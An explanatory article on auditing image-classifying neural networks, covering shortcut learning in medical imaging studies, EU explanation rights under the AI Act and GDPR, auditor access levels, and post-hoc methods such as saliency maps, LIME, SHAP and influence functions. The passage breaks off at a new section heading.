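# Auditing the decisions of neural networks: why opaque models hide their errors and what prototype-based models offer

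## What an audit of a neural network's decision requires

A deep neural network is a computer program that turns an input into an output through many layers of simple arithmetic. Its designers set up the layers, supply a large number of examples, and run a training procedure that adjusts the numbers inside the program until most of the outputs are correct, so no one writes the rules for its decisions. Clinics use such networks to read scans, and lenders and employers use them to score applicants. Most are opaque models, or black boxes, meaning that a person can see the inputs and outputs but cannot follow the reasons that connect them. In an audit, someone able to report a fault examines whether a model's decisions are correct and made for acceptable reasons. Much of the research on auditing concerns networks that classify images, and its findings may not hold for networks that handle text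 or tables.

*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) describes a network that receives a scan of a skin lesion and returns the word "malignant", but gives no reason for calling one lesion malignant and another benign. An auditor would first want to know whether the answer is right, which a biopsy can settle. It is harder to find out what in the image produced the answer, whether the same basis would lead to errors with other patients or another camera, and whether anyone can correct the fault once it is known.

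### From pixels to a class score

An image reaches the network as numbers. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, has three brightness values for each pixel, or 150,528 numbers in all. The backbone, the part of the network that turns an image into lists of numbers, processes them layer by layer. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products and passes the sums through a simple non-linear function, often one that replaces every negative sum with zero. In the usual design for images, early layers combine only neighbouring pixels. Later layers combine the results of earlier ones, so the numbers near the end depend on large regions of the picture.

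ResNet-50, a widely used backbone with about 25 million weights, ends in a grid of 7 by 7 cells. Each cell holds a list of 2,048 numbers that depends mostly on one region of the image. A standard classifier averages the 49 lists into one. The latent space is the space of all possible such lists, and the network represents two images as similar when their lists are close together in it. The positions in a list have no labels such as "irregular border" or "brown".

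The last layer turns the list of 2,048 numbers into class scores. For each class, it multiplies every number by a weight specific to that class and adds the products. Suppose the score for "malignant" is 2.0 and the score for "benign" is 0.5. The softmax function converts these scores into shares that add up to one. The share for "malignant" is e^2.0 / (e^2.0 + e^0.5), or about 0.82, so the network returns "malignant, 82%". That percentage reflects the gap between the two scores, and it should not be read as the frequency of cancer among lesions of this kind unless someone has checked that the two agree.

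All the weights come from training, in which algorithms learn patterns directly from data (Wetzel, Ha and colleagues, 2025, *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics*). For the lesion classifier, the data are images that doctors have labelled. For each image, the training procedure computes a loss, usually the negative logarithm of the share that the network gave to the correct label. In the example, the loss is 0.20 if the lesion is malignant and 1.70 if it is benign. The procedure shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many times over the whole collection. Because the loss measures only how well the network's output matches the labels, the network can lower it just as well by using a shortcut, a feature that goes with the right answer in the training data but is not a valid reason for it, such as a ruler that doctors lay beside suspicious lesions.

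### Why the weights do not yield a reason

An auditor who had every weight could, given enough time, recompute the 0.82 by hand, but this would confirm the output without explaining it. Each weight multiplies one unnamed quantity to help compute another, and its effect on the result varies because the non-linear functions set different sums to zero for each image. If the network responds to irregular borders, that response may depend on thousands of weights that also serve other purposes. Hatherley and colleagues argue that a model with millions of parameters exceeds human short-term memory, so a doctor who inspected a diagnostic system would not understand its reasoning.

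The philosopher Anders Søgaard distinguishes between inference opacity and training opacity. Inference opacity means that experts cannot tell by inspecting a network why an input leads to an output. Training opacity means that they cannot tell how the training data led to the network's particular weights. Small changes in the data or in the order of the examples can alter the final model. An auditor who has gone through all the training data may suspect that a feature such as a ruler in the images affects the model's decisions, but still has to examine the trained model to find out whether it does.

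Jenna Burrell's *How the machine thinks* (2016) distinguishes three reasons why people cannot see into a model: its size and complexity, intentional secrecy by companies or states, and technical illiteracy, meaning a lack of the skills needed to read code. García-Martín and Lavesson (2017), in *Is it ethical to avoid error analysis?*, describe the opacity that remains without secrecy or illiteracy as a mismatch between the model's mathematics and human styles of interpretation.

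Publishing the code removes secrecy, and García-Martín and Lavesson recommend it for that purpose, though they observe that a company's own researchers could always examine their model despite the secrecy. Publication also helps indirectly with illiteracy, since a patient who cannot read code can ask somebody who can. It does not resolve the mismatch, because even the developers, who always had the code, cannot read the reason for a decision in it. A neural network's code describes the layers and the training procedure, but the model's behaviour depends on the weights, so an outsider who wants to run and test the model also needs the weights, and preferably the training data.

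### Three kinds of fault

The plainest fault is a wrong answer, such as a melanoma that the network labels benign. Comparison with the truth reveals it, and a count over a set of test cases gives an error rate. Some wrong answers are ordinary noise that any classifier will produce. García-Martín and Lavesson use the term error analysis for the work of separating such noise from errors that have a systematic cause, and they hold that researchers who skip it act unethically even when their accuracy figures are good. (They reserve the charge of falsification for researchers who leave results out on purpose.)

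An example from Hanna Wallach and Moritz Hardt shows how an average can hide unequal error rates across groups. A model that sorts user names into real and fake is right 95% of the time overall. It does well on American names but is right only 50% of the time on names from other cultures, no better than a coin toss. The average hides this because, given these figures, names from other cultures can make up at most a tenth of the test set. The training procedure worked as intended, but the model did poorly on these names because the training data contained very few of them. A lesion classifier trained mostly on images of people with light skin could fail in the same way.

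To find such a gap, an auditor must know which group each test case belongs to. This often requires data on ethnicity or health, which European law restricts. The European Union loosened these rules in July 2026, when it amended its AI Act, the general law on artificial intelligence, through a regulation known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) by the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), a think tank, a new article allows providers and deployers of any AI system to process such data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The article does not require them to look for bias.

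A right answer for a bad reason is harder to catch than a wrong one, because it counts as correct in any test of accuracy. Suppose that a ruler lies beside every malignant lesion, and beside no benign one, in both the training and test images. A network that responds only to the ruler will score 100% on the test images, overall and in every group of patients, but it will miss malignant lesions in a clinic where nobody uses rulers. Accuracy figures from the original images cannot reveal this fault, however finely the auditor divides them. The auditor has to find out what the decisions are based on, and someone with medical knowledge has to judge whether that basis is acceptable.

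### One decision and the whole model

Wetzel and colleagues distinguish between local and global explanations. A local explanation identifies the parts of a single input that affect its prediction, while a global explanation identifies the features that affect the model's predictions in general. For the lesion classifier, "The ruler in this patient's image raised the malignant score" is a local explanation, and "Rulers raise the malignant score" is a global one.

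A global explanation of a network does not imply a local one, or the reverse. The network may rely on rulers in general, but that has no bearing on a patient whose image contains no ruler, and a true explanation of one odd image may reveal little about the next thousand. An auditor needs a local explanation to learn why a patient received a particular result, and something closer to a global one to learn where else the network will go wrong. Repair also requires global knowledge, since changing the weights to fix one image can alter the results for all the others.

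Wetzel and colleagues also separate mechanistic interpretation, which traces how the operations inside the model express a solution, from functional interpretation, which relates inputs to outputs without examining the steps between them. They report that critics find the word "interpretability" too imprecise to define a problem. The complaint is fair, and an audit can largely avoid it by stating at the start which decision or range of decisions it has to explain, and to whom.

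### Who needs the explanation

Developers need enough detail to repair the model. Wetzel and colleagues describe the developers' aim as finding the features or steps that cause an error, then adjusting the model or the data.

A clinician has a different problem, deciding what to do with the patient in the room. Hatherley and colleagues summarise three difficulties that the philosopher Krishnan identified in 2020. Without access to the model's reasoning, clinicians may lack justification for accepting an output, cannot detect bias or spurious reasoning behind it, and have no rational way to settle a disagreement with the system. Hatherley and colleagues reply that clinicians can address some of these difficulties without seeing inside the model, because information about its reliability can help them justify following or overruling it. That seems right for routine cases, but such information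 helps much less with a disagreement over one particular lesion, since an overall reliability figure is the same for every lesion.

People affected by a decision usually need an explanation so that they can contest the decision. *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision-making* (2026), a paper from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that people who cannot see why a system turned them down for credit, insurance or a job cannot challenge an unfair or erroneous decision. Regulators need material that they can check without relying on the company's word. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), national bodies that protect fundamental rights can obtain documentation kept under the AI Act through the market surveillance authority, which must request it from the provider or the deployer where necessary. This documentation can describe the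 training data and the test results, but it will not contain the reason for a decision if nobody has established that reason.

### What European law requires

Article 86 of the AI Act gives affected people a right to an explanation. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* page, it covers decisions that a deployer, the organisation using the system, bases on output from a high-risk system listed in Annex III. That annex includes systems for employment, education, law enforcement and access to essential services. It also includes safety components of critical infrastructure such as road traffic and the water supply, but Steptoe's *What are the rights provided by the EU AI Act?* notes that Article 86 excludes these. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must believe that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must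 then give a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

This wording does not expressly require an account of what happened inside the network. A bank might try to comply by stating that an automated score was decisive and that low income was the main element. Article 86 does not spell out how anyone should verify whether low income in fact produced the score.

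It is also unclear when Article 86 takes practical effect. The Austrian social ministry, in *Enlightenment 4.0* (2025), told consumers that the right would apply from 2 August 2026, and the Omnibus did not change that date. The Omnibus mainly postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, until 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for products under Annex I. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so formally it has applied since August 2026. But the postponed sections contain the rules that classify a system as high-risk. The amended Article 111 also exempts operators of high-risk systems that were in use before Chapter III applies, unless the design of those systems changes significantly afterwards; systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. Taken literally, the exemption covers every Annex III system now in use, and Article 86 would have little or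 no practical effect before December 2027. However, the postponement clause does not mention Article 86, and a court could read the provisions differently.

Even then, the patient with the skin lesion appears to have no right under Article 86 if the classifier is sold as a medical device. Medical devices fall under Annex I, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, and the right covers only systems listed in Annex III.

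An older right comes from Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, which entitles people to meaningful information about the logic involved in certain automated decisions about them. Article 86 of the AI Act applies only where EU law does not already provide such a right, and a commentary from AlgoSoc expects it to remain secondary to the GDPR, partly for this reason. The GDPR right applies mainly to decisions based solely on automated processing, so it may well not cover a decision by a doctor who treats the network's output as one consideration among several.

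The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted the GDPR right to an explanation of automated decisions in February 2025, in case C-203/22. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract after an automated credit assessment by the firm Dun & Bradstreet. The court held that the customer could demand an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to the personal data to reach the result. Neither a complex mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step would satisfy that demand. A company that claims trade secrecy must submit the disputed information to the supervisory authority or the court, which weighs the interests on both sides. The court added that it could be enough to tell the customer how far different personal data would have changed the result. A company can find that out by changing the inputs and rerunning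 the model, without interpreting its weights.

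## Testing an opaque network from outside

An auditor cannot read the reason for a decision from the network's weights, but can learn a good deal by running the network on chosen inputs and comparing its outputs with the correct answers. The auditor usually starts by measuring accuracy on cases that the developers kept out of training, then breaks the errors down by subgroup, repeats the test on data from another site, and finally changes one feature of an input to see whether the output changes.

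An invented example shows how these steps work. A hospital trains a network to detect a lung disease and tests it on 1,000 X-rays. One scanner leaves a small mark in the corner of its images. Staff use that scanner mainly for the sickest patients, so the mark appears on 90 of the 100 diseased X-rays but only 45 of the 900 healthy ones. Unknown to the auditor, the network has learned only this shortcut, and it returns "diseased" whenever the mark is present and "healthy" whenever it is absent.

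### Accuracy on held-out cases

Developers normally set aside part of their labelled data before training and use it only for testing. A network that had merely memorised its training images would do badly on these held-out cases. The network in the example flags every patient with a mark, of whom 90 are ill and 45 are healthy. It is right about the 90 ill patients it flags and the 855 healthy patients without a mark, so it is right in 945 of 1,000 cases, or 94.5%.

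A program that returned "healthy" for everyone would be 90% accurate, because only a tenth of the patients are ill. An auditor should therefore also ask for the sensitivity, which is the share of diseased patients that the network flags (90% here), and the specificity, which is the share of healthy patients that it clears (95% here). These high figures don't reveal the shortcut, because the held-out X-rays come from the same scanners, used in the same way, as the training X-rays.

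Medical studies often report a single figure, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). It equals the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen diseased case higher than a randomly chosen healthy one, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The network that responds only to the mark has an AUC of 0.925.

### Error rates by subgroup

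The auditor might next compare men with women, or older patients with younger ones. If the mark is about equally common in all these groups, their error rates will be similar and the shortcut will stay hidden. Sorting the X-rays by the mark reveals the shortcut, because the network returns "diseased" for all 135 X-rays with the mark and "healthy" for all 865 without it. Within either group it cannot tell a sick patient from a healthy one, and its AUC is 0.5. But the auditor has to think of sorting the images this way and, if the mark is hard to see, needs a record of which scanner produced each image.

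Something similar happened with real data. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the images were labelled as pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. Zech and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the fact that most Mount Sinai images were of inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department. Mount Sinai's labels also included cases in which a radiologist had mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility.

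Zech and colleagues trained a pneumonia-detection network on images from Mount Sinai and the NIH. It reached an AUC of 0.931 on held-out images from both hospitals combined, but only 0.805 on Mount Sinai's images alone and 0.733 on the NIH's. Part of the combined score probably came from recognising the hospital. Ranking patients only by their hospital's pneumonia rate, without using the images, gave an AUC of 0.861 on the combined set.

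A network that the researchers trained to recognise the hospital identified the source of more than 99.9% of the held-out images from the two hospitals. Another network distinguished Mount Sinai's inpatient wards from its emergency department with no errors in 6,254 images, and pneumonia was more common on the wards. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the archive stored the emergency department's images with inverted colours. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images by hand. Even data from a single hospital can therefore contain subgroups that nobody has thought to compare.

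To test whether the difference in disease rates was responsible, Zech and colleagues assembled training groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. When both hospitals had that rate, the AUC was 0.739 on held-out images from the two hospitals and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% for Mount Sinai and 0.1% for the NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 on the held-out images but fell to 0.641 in Indiana. The imbalance had improved the ordinary test result even though the network performed worse on patients elsewhere.

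### Data from another site

Suppose a second hospital with the same number of patients and the same disease rate starts using the network in the example. There, the mark appears on 5% of the diseased X-rays and 5% of the healthy ones.

| | First hospital | Second hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Diseased patients flagged | 90 of 100 | 5 of 100 |
| Healthy patients flagged | 45 of 900 | 45 of 900 |
| Accuracy | 94.5% | 86.0% |
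| AUC | 0.925 | 0.5 |

The network has become worthless. It misses 95 of the 100 diseased patients, and the patients it flags are no more likely to be ill than anyone else, since 5 of the 50 have the disease. Yet its accuracy falls by only 8.5 points, which the hospital might attribute to different equipment or harder cases.

Early networks for detecting COVID-19 in chest X-rays had this weakness. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt such networks, modeled on earlier publications, many of which had taken their positive and negative images from different sources. Their first dataset combined 408 positive images from a collection of figures in scientific articles and other online material with 112,120 negative images from the NIH. A network could therefore separate the two classes by any consistent difference between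 the sources, such as the style of the lettering. They also assembled a second dataset, which they expected to be less prone to this problem because all its images came from the same region of Spain.

DeGrave and colleagues trained networks on each of two datasets. The AUC was above 0.99 on held-out images from the training dataset, but 0.76 and 0.70 on images from the other dataset. Since 0.5 is chance level, the networks lost about half or somewhat more of their advantage over chance. Taking all the images from one region had not solved the problem.

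DeGrave and colleagues published the study in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021. At the time, DeGrave believed such networks were rarely or never used clinically, according to the Allen School (2021), the team's computer science school at the University of Washington. At least one of the networks, COVID-Net, had reached several hospitals, but it was unclear whether doctors used it for patients or only for research.

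A network can score lower at another site for several reasons, and DeGrave and colleagues tested some alternatives to the shortcut explanation. Simpler networks did no better on outside data. The gap also remained when the researchers counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 in it, so differences in labelling did not seem to explain it either.

Scores can also fall on new data from the same hospital. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, describe a COVID-19 network with an AUC of 0.76 on one set of X-rays and 0.67 on another from the same institution, collected over a period that ran almost a year longer. To investigate the drop, they retrained the network in several ways and re-split the original training data 200 times. The drop showed that something was wrong, but not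 whether the network was relying on a shortcut.

Zech's network trained on both Mount Sinai and the NIH scored 0.815 in Indiana, well below its pooled score of 0.931 but slightly above its score for Mount Sinai alone. It seems to have ranked patients in Indiana about as well as those at Mount Sinai, and the pooled score was already misleadingly high. The Indiana score is also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.745 to 0.885, because only 39 of the X-rays there showed pneumonia.

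A good score at a new site also doesn't prove that the network uses acceptable reasons, because some shortcuts exist everywhere. Zech and colleagues give the example of a collapsed lung, which doctors often treat by inserting a tube into the chest. A network could learn to detect the tube and do well at any hospital where many of the test patients had already received treatment. It could then miss an untreated patient in the emergency department, for whom the diagnosis matters most. DeGrave and colleagues make a similar point about a patient's sex, which a network can recognise in X-rays from different hospitals. If the disease is more common in one sex at both sites, that shortcut will raise the score at both.

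### Changing one part of the input

In the invented example, the auditor could erase the mark from the 135 X-rays that have it and add it to the other 865. The lungs would look the same, but all 1,000 answers would change. No other test from outside gives such direct evidence of what the network responds to.

DeGrave and colleagues ran such a test on laterality markers, the small letters or metal tokens that mark the patient's left or right side on an X-ray. The markers differed in style between COVID-19-positive and COVID-19-negative images, so the researchers swapped the markers of one positive and one negative X-ray. The swap raised the network's estimated probability of COVID-19 for the negative image from about one in a million to about 50%. The probability for the positive image fell but stayed above 98%. The network therefore used the markers, but it also relied on other features of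 the images.

Any edit to an image might change a network's output, whatever the edited part shows, so DeGrave and colleagues also swapped 1,000 randomly chosen patches of the same size as a control. None of these swaps lowered the positive image's score as much as swapping the marker did, and only four raised the negative image's score more. They also moved the shoulders in a negative image to the top corners, where shoulders tended to appear in positive images. This raised the score significantly, but the predicted probability of COVID-19 remained below 1%.

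*Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (Lapuschkin et al., 2019) describes a well-known case outside medicine, in which a classifier used a copyright tag to identify horses. The title refers to a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's posture. The classifier, an older design rather than a deep network, was trained on a public collection in which about a fifth of the horse pictures carried a photographer's copyright tag. When the researchers removed the tag from a horse picture, the classifier no longer recognised the horse, and when they pasted it onto a picture of a car, the classifier returned "horse". Accuracy on held-out pictures did not reveal the problem, because the tag appeared in those pictures too.

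The weakness of this method is that the auditor must first suspect the right feature. DeGrave and colleagues got the idea of testing the markers partly from saliency maps, pictures that highlight the parts of an input that an algorithm rates as important for the output. Auditors can also find candidate features by looking through the images or asking the staff who take them.

An auditor who suspects the right feature may still wrongly conclude that it does not matter, because the model can get the same information elsewhere. Adler, Falk and colleagues (2016), in *Auditing Black-box Models for Indirect Influence*, illustrate this with housing loans. If people of different races live in different districts, a model that never receives an applicant's race can still discriminate through the postcode. Changing the race on the application form would then leave the decision unchanged. They propose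 altering the other data just enough that nobody can predict race from them, and measuring how much accuracy the model loses on the altered data.

The method was developed for tabular data and would be much harder to apply to images. Zech and colleagues divided each NIH X-ray into 49 regions and found that, on average, 36 of the regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. Erasing the metal token in the corner would therefore leave the network with many other clues to the hospital.

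### How many tests a rare fault needs

An auditor who finds no failures in a series of random tests can put an upper limit on the failure rate. If the rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent tests is (1 − p)^n. With 95% confidence, the auditor can rule out any rate for which this chance is below 5%. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the highest rate not ruled out is about 3/n. A hundred tests without a failure are therefore compatible with a failure rate of up to about 3%, and lowering the limit to 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 tests without a failure.

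Auditing a small subgroup with a random sample requires far more test cases. If 1% of patients have a certain implant and the auditor wants the same limit of 1 in 1,000 for them, about 3,000 of the tested patients must have the implant. A random sample would need about 300,000 patients to include that many, but an auditor who can select patients with the implant beforehand needs only the 3,000. Either way, someone has to establish the correct diagnosis for each of the 3,000, and a single failure by the network among them would raise the limit to about 1 in 630.

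The limit also applies only to cases like those in the sample, so an error-free record at one hospital does not limit the failure rate at another. Because testing counts only wrong answers, even a very long error-free record does not rule out a shortcut that always gives the right answer in the sample, like the ruler beside every malignant lesion.

A company may also behave differently when it knows it is being audited. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, consider a company that can replace its model after the audit, as long as the new model repeats the answers the auditor has already seen. They prove that if the model is flexible enough to fit any set of answers, no strategy for choosing queries gives a better guarantee than random sampling. The answers the auditor has seen then don't limit how the model answers other queries.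 The proof covers yes-or-no classifiers and tests that compare groups, for example by the share of applicants a bank accepts, so it is more relevant to bias audits than to finding a single faulty diagnosis.

### What access an auditor needs

The tests in this section mostly require reliable labels and the ability to submit inputs and see outputs. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, call this access black-box and consider it too little for a rigorous audit. As far as was publicly known at the time, outside audits of the most advanced AI systems had relied on black-box access. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the numbers that certain layers compute. White-box access lets the auditor examine all the weights and internal values, train the model further, and compute gradients, which show how small changes to an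 input or a weight would affect the output.

Casper and colleagues also want auditors to have what they call outside-the-box access, which covers the training data, code, documentation, details of how the system is used, and the results of the developer's own tests.

Auditors who can only query a model cannot try every possible input, so they have to guess where its faults might lie. Gradients make the search more efficient because they show which small changes to an image would push the output most quickly towards an error. Studying the model's internals can also provide evidence that a fault is absent. For instance, if the internal values contain no trace of a user's political views, the model is unlikely to adapt its answers to them. When a test uncovers a fault, developers who know only the failing inputs can do little except train on them, which may leave the underlying cause in place.

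The pneumonia study especially supports the request for outside-the-box access, because an auditor who knew how far the pneumonia rates in the two hospitals' training images differed would have had good reason to suspect a shortcut before running any tests. An auditor can also test a dataset directly. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) describes networks that each check for one irrelevant property, such as the sharpness of an image. If such a network can separate the positive from the negative X-rays, a model could use that property as a shortcut. Sharpness and contrast were available as shortcuts in COVIDx, a public collection of COVID-19 X-rays, but not in three collections that medical professionals had put together.

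Such checks remain relevant. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) names shortcut learning as a major reason for the lack of clinically usable COVID-19 imaging models a year into the pandemic. It adds that the problem also affects other diseases and network designs, and that more data does not necessarily help. The paper presents free software that examines a collection of X-rays before anyone trains a model on it.

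The case for white-box access is less certain, because it depends on how well auditors can interpret what they find inside the model. Casper and colleagues concede that current methods for doing this are imperfect and that nobody yet knows how to analyse large models thoroughly. But auditors cannot use these methods without white-box access.

Companies object that wider access could expose their trade secrets, and a leaked model could also help people who want to misuse it. While lobbying the European Union over the AI Act in 2021, Google also claimed that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than access to its source code, such as testing inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. Google's claim is reasonable if performance means the error rate, which nobody can read off the code. But it does not address access to weights and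 training data, or why a model made a particular decision.

Casper and colleagues propose preventing leaks by having auditors run their analyses through an interface that does not let them copy the weights. Alternatively, auditors could work in a secure room at the company, much as inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency visit nuclear sites. Confidentiality agreements and rules against conflicts of interest, both common in financial auditing, would add legal protection. These measures would not remove the risk entirely, because some combinations of internal values might allow an auditor to reconstruct the weights. Designing an interface that is both secure and flexible enough is still an open research problem.

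Casper and colleagues expect developers to keep restricting auditors' access unless the law requires otherwise, since an audit could reveal poor performance and expose developers to liability. Because a weak audit can create false confidence in a system, they want every audit report to state the auditor's access and methods.

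## Explaining an opaque network after training

Editing one part of an input shows whether that part matters, but the auditor first has to suspect that part. Post-hoc explanations, which a separate method produces after training, can suggest where to look. Saliency maps helped DeGrave's team decide where to look before the team swapped the markers on COVID-19 X-rays. Other methods build a simple model that imitates the network on inputs close to a given one, or search the training data for cases related to the decision.

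### Saliency maps

The simplest saliency map is a gradient. For each of the 150,528 numbers in a colour image, it gives the rate at which a class score would change if that number changed slightly. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) writes this as E(x) = ∂S/∂x, where x is the image and S is the score. If raising one brightness value by 0.01 would raise the malignant score by 0.002, the gradient for that value is 0.2. A program computes all these rates in one backward pass through the network and displays the large ones as bright pixels.

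A gradient describes only small changes. Suppose that each tick on a ruler adds 0.1 to the malignant score, up to a limit of ten ticks. In an image with twenty ticks, removing one changes nothing, so the gradient is zero, although erasing the whole ruler would lower the score by 1.0. Integrated gradients, another method, deals with this by starting from a baseline image x̄, often a black one, and averaging the gradients on the way to the real image:

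E(x) = (x − x̄) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(x̄ + α(x − x̄))/∂x dα

In the ruler example, the gradient is 0.1 over the first half of the path from zero to twenty ticks and zero over the second half. The average is 0.05, and multiplying it by twenty gives the correct 1.0. But the result depends on the baseline. With a black baseline, a black pixel always receives a value of zero because x − x̄ is zero there, which is a problem if the evidence for cancer is a dark patch of skin.

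Two other variants matter for the tests below. SmoothGrad averages the maps of many noisy copies of the image. Guided Backpropagation discards negative values at each non-linear step on the way back through the network, which produces much cleaner maps.

Grad-CAM works on the grid of cells near the end of the network, where each cell holds a list of numbers. For each position in the list, it measures how strongly the class score depends on the number there, averages this over the grid, and uses the average as that position's weight. It then computes the weighted sum of the numbers in each cell, sets negative sums to zero, and stretches the grid over the image. The following invented network has only four cells with two numbers each. Its last layer averages the four lists, multiplies the first number of the averaged list by 2 and the second by −1, and adds the results.

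| Cell | Numbers in the cell | Contribution to the malignant score |
|---|---|---|
| Top left | 4, 0 | 2.0 |
| Top right | 1, 2 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 0, 2 | −0.5 |
| Bottom right | 1, 0 | 0.5 |

The contributions add up to the score of 2.0, and Grad-CAM would highlight the top left corner. In networks that end this way, such as ResNet-50, the cell totals add up exactly to the score, apart from any constant in the last layer, before Grad-CAM drops the negative cells. But the map does not show why the top left cell contains a 4. The cell may cover a ruler, the edge of the lesion, or both, and its value can also depend on pixels outside it.

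Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives an example in which two maps of the evidence in a photograph of a dog, one for "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute", look essentially the same. The maps show which pixels are relevant but not how the network used them. Researchers often print only the map for the correct class, so readers cannot notice the problem.

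### Local stand-in models

LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, needs only the network's outputs, so it works with any type of model. It divides the image into regions, makes many copies, each with some of the regions greyed out, and runs the network on all of them. Then it fits a simple weighted sum that predicts the network's output from which regions are visible, counting copies close to the original more heavily, and gives the weights in that sum as the explanation.

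Suppose the image in the skin-lesion example has just two regions, the lesion and the ruler. To keep the arithmetic simple, the stand-in model below gives all four copies equal weight.

| Visible regions | Network's share for "malignant" | Stand-in's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Lesion only | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Ruler only | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Both | 0.82 | 0.84 |

The best-fitting sum starts at 0.12 and adds 0.16 for the lesion and 0.56 for the ruler. An auditor would correctly conclude that the ruler matters more. Each of the sum's predictions is off by 0.02 because the two regions together add slightly less than the sum of their separate effects, and a simple sum cannot represent that.

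SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) divides the gap between the network's output and a baseline output among the features. It assigns each feature its Shapley value, a measure from game theory that averages the feature's effect over every order in which the features could be added. Adding the ruler raises the share by 0.60 when the lesion is hidden and by 0.52 when it is visible, so SHAP assigns the ruler 0.56. It assigns the lesion the average of 0.20 and 0.12, or 0.16. The two values add up to the whole rise from 0.10 to 0.82. SHAP and LIME agree here, but they can differ when there are more regions or when LIME weights the copies unequally. An image with 50 regions has more than a quadrillion combinations, so programs test only a sample, and the result can vary from one sample to the next.

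Ribeiro and colleagues, who introduced LIME in 2016, used it to expose a classifier that recognised wolves by the snow behind them. They had picked the training pictures to produce that fault. LIME suits this kind of case because the snow occupies its own regions of the image. If a network relies on the sharpness or contrast of the whole image, LIME cannot assign the shortcut to any region. The copies LIME makes by greying out regions also look unlike anything in the training data, so a change in the output may be partly due to the grey.

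### Retrieved cases

A program can also explain a decision by showing similar training images. It computes the latent vector of the new image, measures its distance from the latent vectors of all the training images, and shows the nearest images with their diagnoses. Doctors may find this natural, since they also compare new patients with earlier ones.

However, an ordinary classifier does not use its training images when it makes a decision. If the hospital deleted the displayed image from its archive, the network would still give the same output. The image may have affected the weights during training, but so may thousands of others. Distance in latent space does not measure that effect, so a similar training image may have played no part in the decision.

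The nearest training image can even be one that the network scores quite differently. Suppose each image's latent list contains two numbers, and the network uses only the first as its malignant score. The new image has the list (2, 5), training image A has (2, 0), and training image B has (0, 5). The program retrieves B because its distance from the new image is 2, while A's is 5. But B's score is 0, while A and the new image both score 2.

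Influence functions try to measure the effect of a training image directly. The obvious way would be to retrain the network without the image, but that takes a full training run for every image. Koh and Liang proposed an estimate in 2017 that avoids retraining:

change in loss on the new image ≈ (1/n) · g_newᵀ H⁻¹ g_old

Here n is the number of training images, and g_new and g_old are the gradients of the loss with respect to the weights, on the new image and on the training image. The Hessian, H, measures how sharply the training loss curves around the final weights. In a model with a single weight, if n = 1,000, g_new = 0.4, g_old = 0.5 and H = 2, removing the training image would raise the loss on the new image by about 0.0001, so including it helped slightly.

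The formula assumes that the loss curves upward in every direction around the final weights. In deep networks, the loss is often nearly flat in many directions, and dividing by a curvature close to zero can make the estimate enormous. With 25 million weights, H has about 600 trillion entries, so programs also have to approximate it. Basu, Pope and Feizi tested such estimates in *Influence functions in deep learning are fragile* (2020) and found them fairly accurate for shallow networks but often wrong for deeper ones.

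A newer method combines influence with saliency. In an experiment from *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), which used small pictures of dogs, ships and cars, the researchers tied a patch to the dog class during training and then pasted it onto test pictures of ships. The more common the patch had been in training, the more often the network classified these ships as dogs, and the more of the pixels highlighted by the method fell inside the patch. This result is encouraging, but the researchers knew which test images to examine because they had planted the patch.

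MMD-critic, which Kim, Khanna and Koyejo introduced in 2016, summarises a dataset by selecting a few representative examples whose distribution resembles that of the full data as closely as possible. It then adds "criticisms", examples from the places where the match is worst. If nine lesions measure about 5 mm and one measures 20 mm, a 5 mm lesion would be the representative and the 20 mm one the criticism. An auditor can use the criticisms to find rare kinds of patients on whom the network should be tested separately. The paper calls its representative examples prototypes, but the network does not compare new images with them, and the selection alone does not explain why the network made a decision.

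### Whether the maps depend on the network

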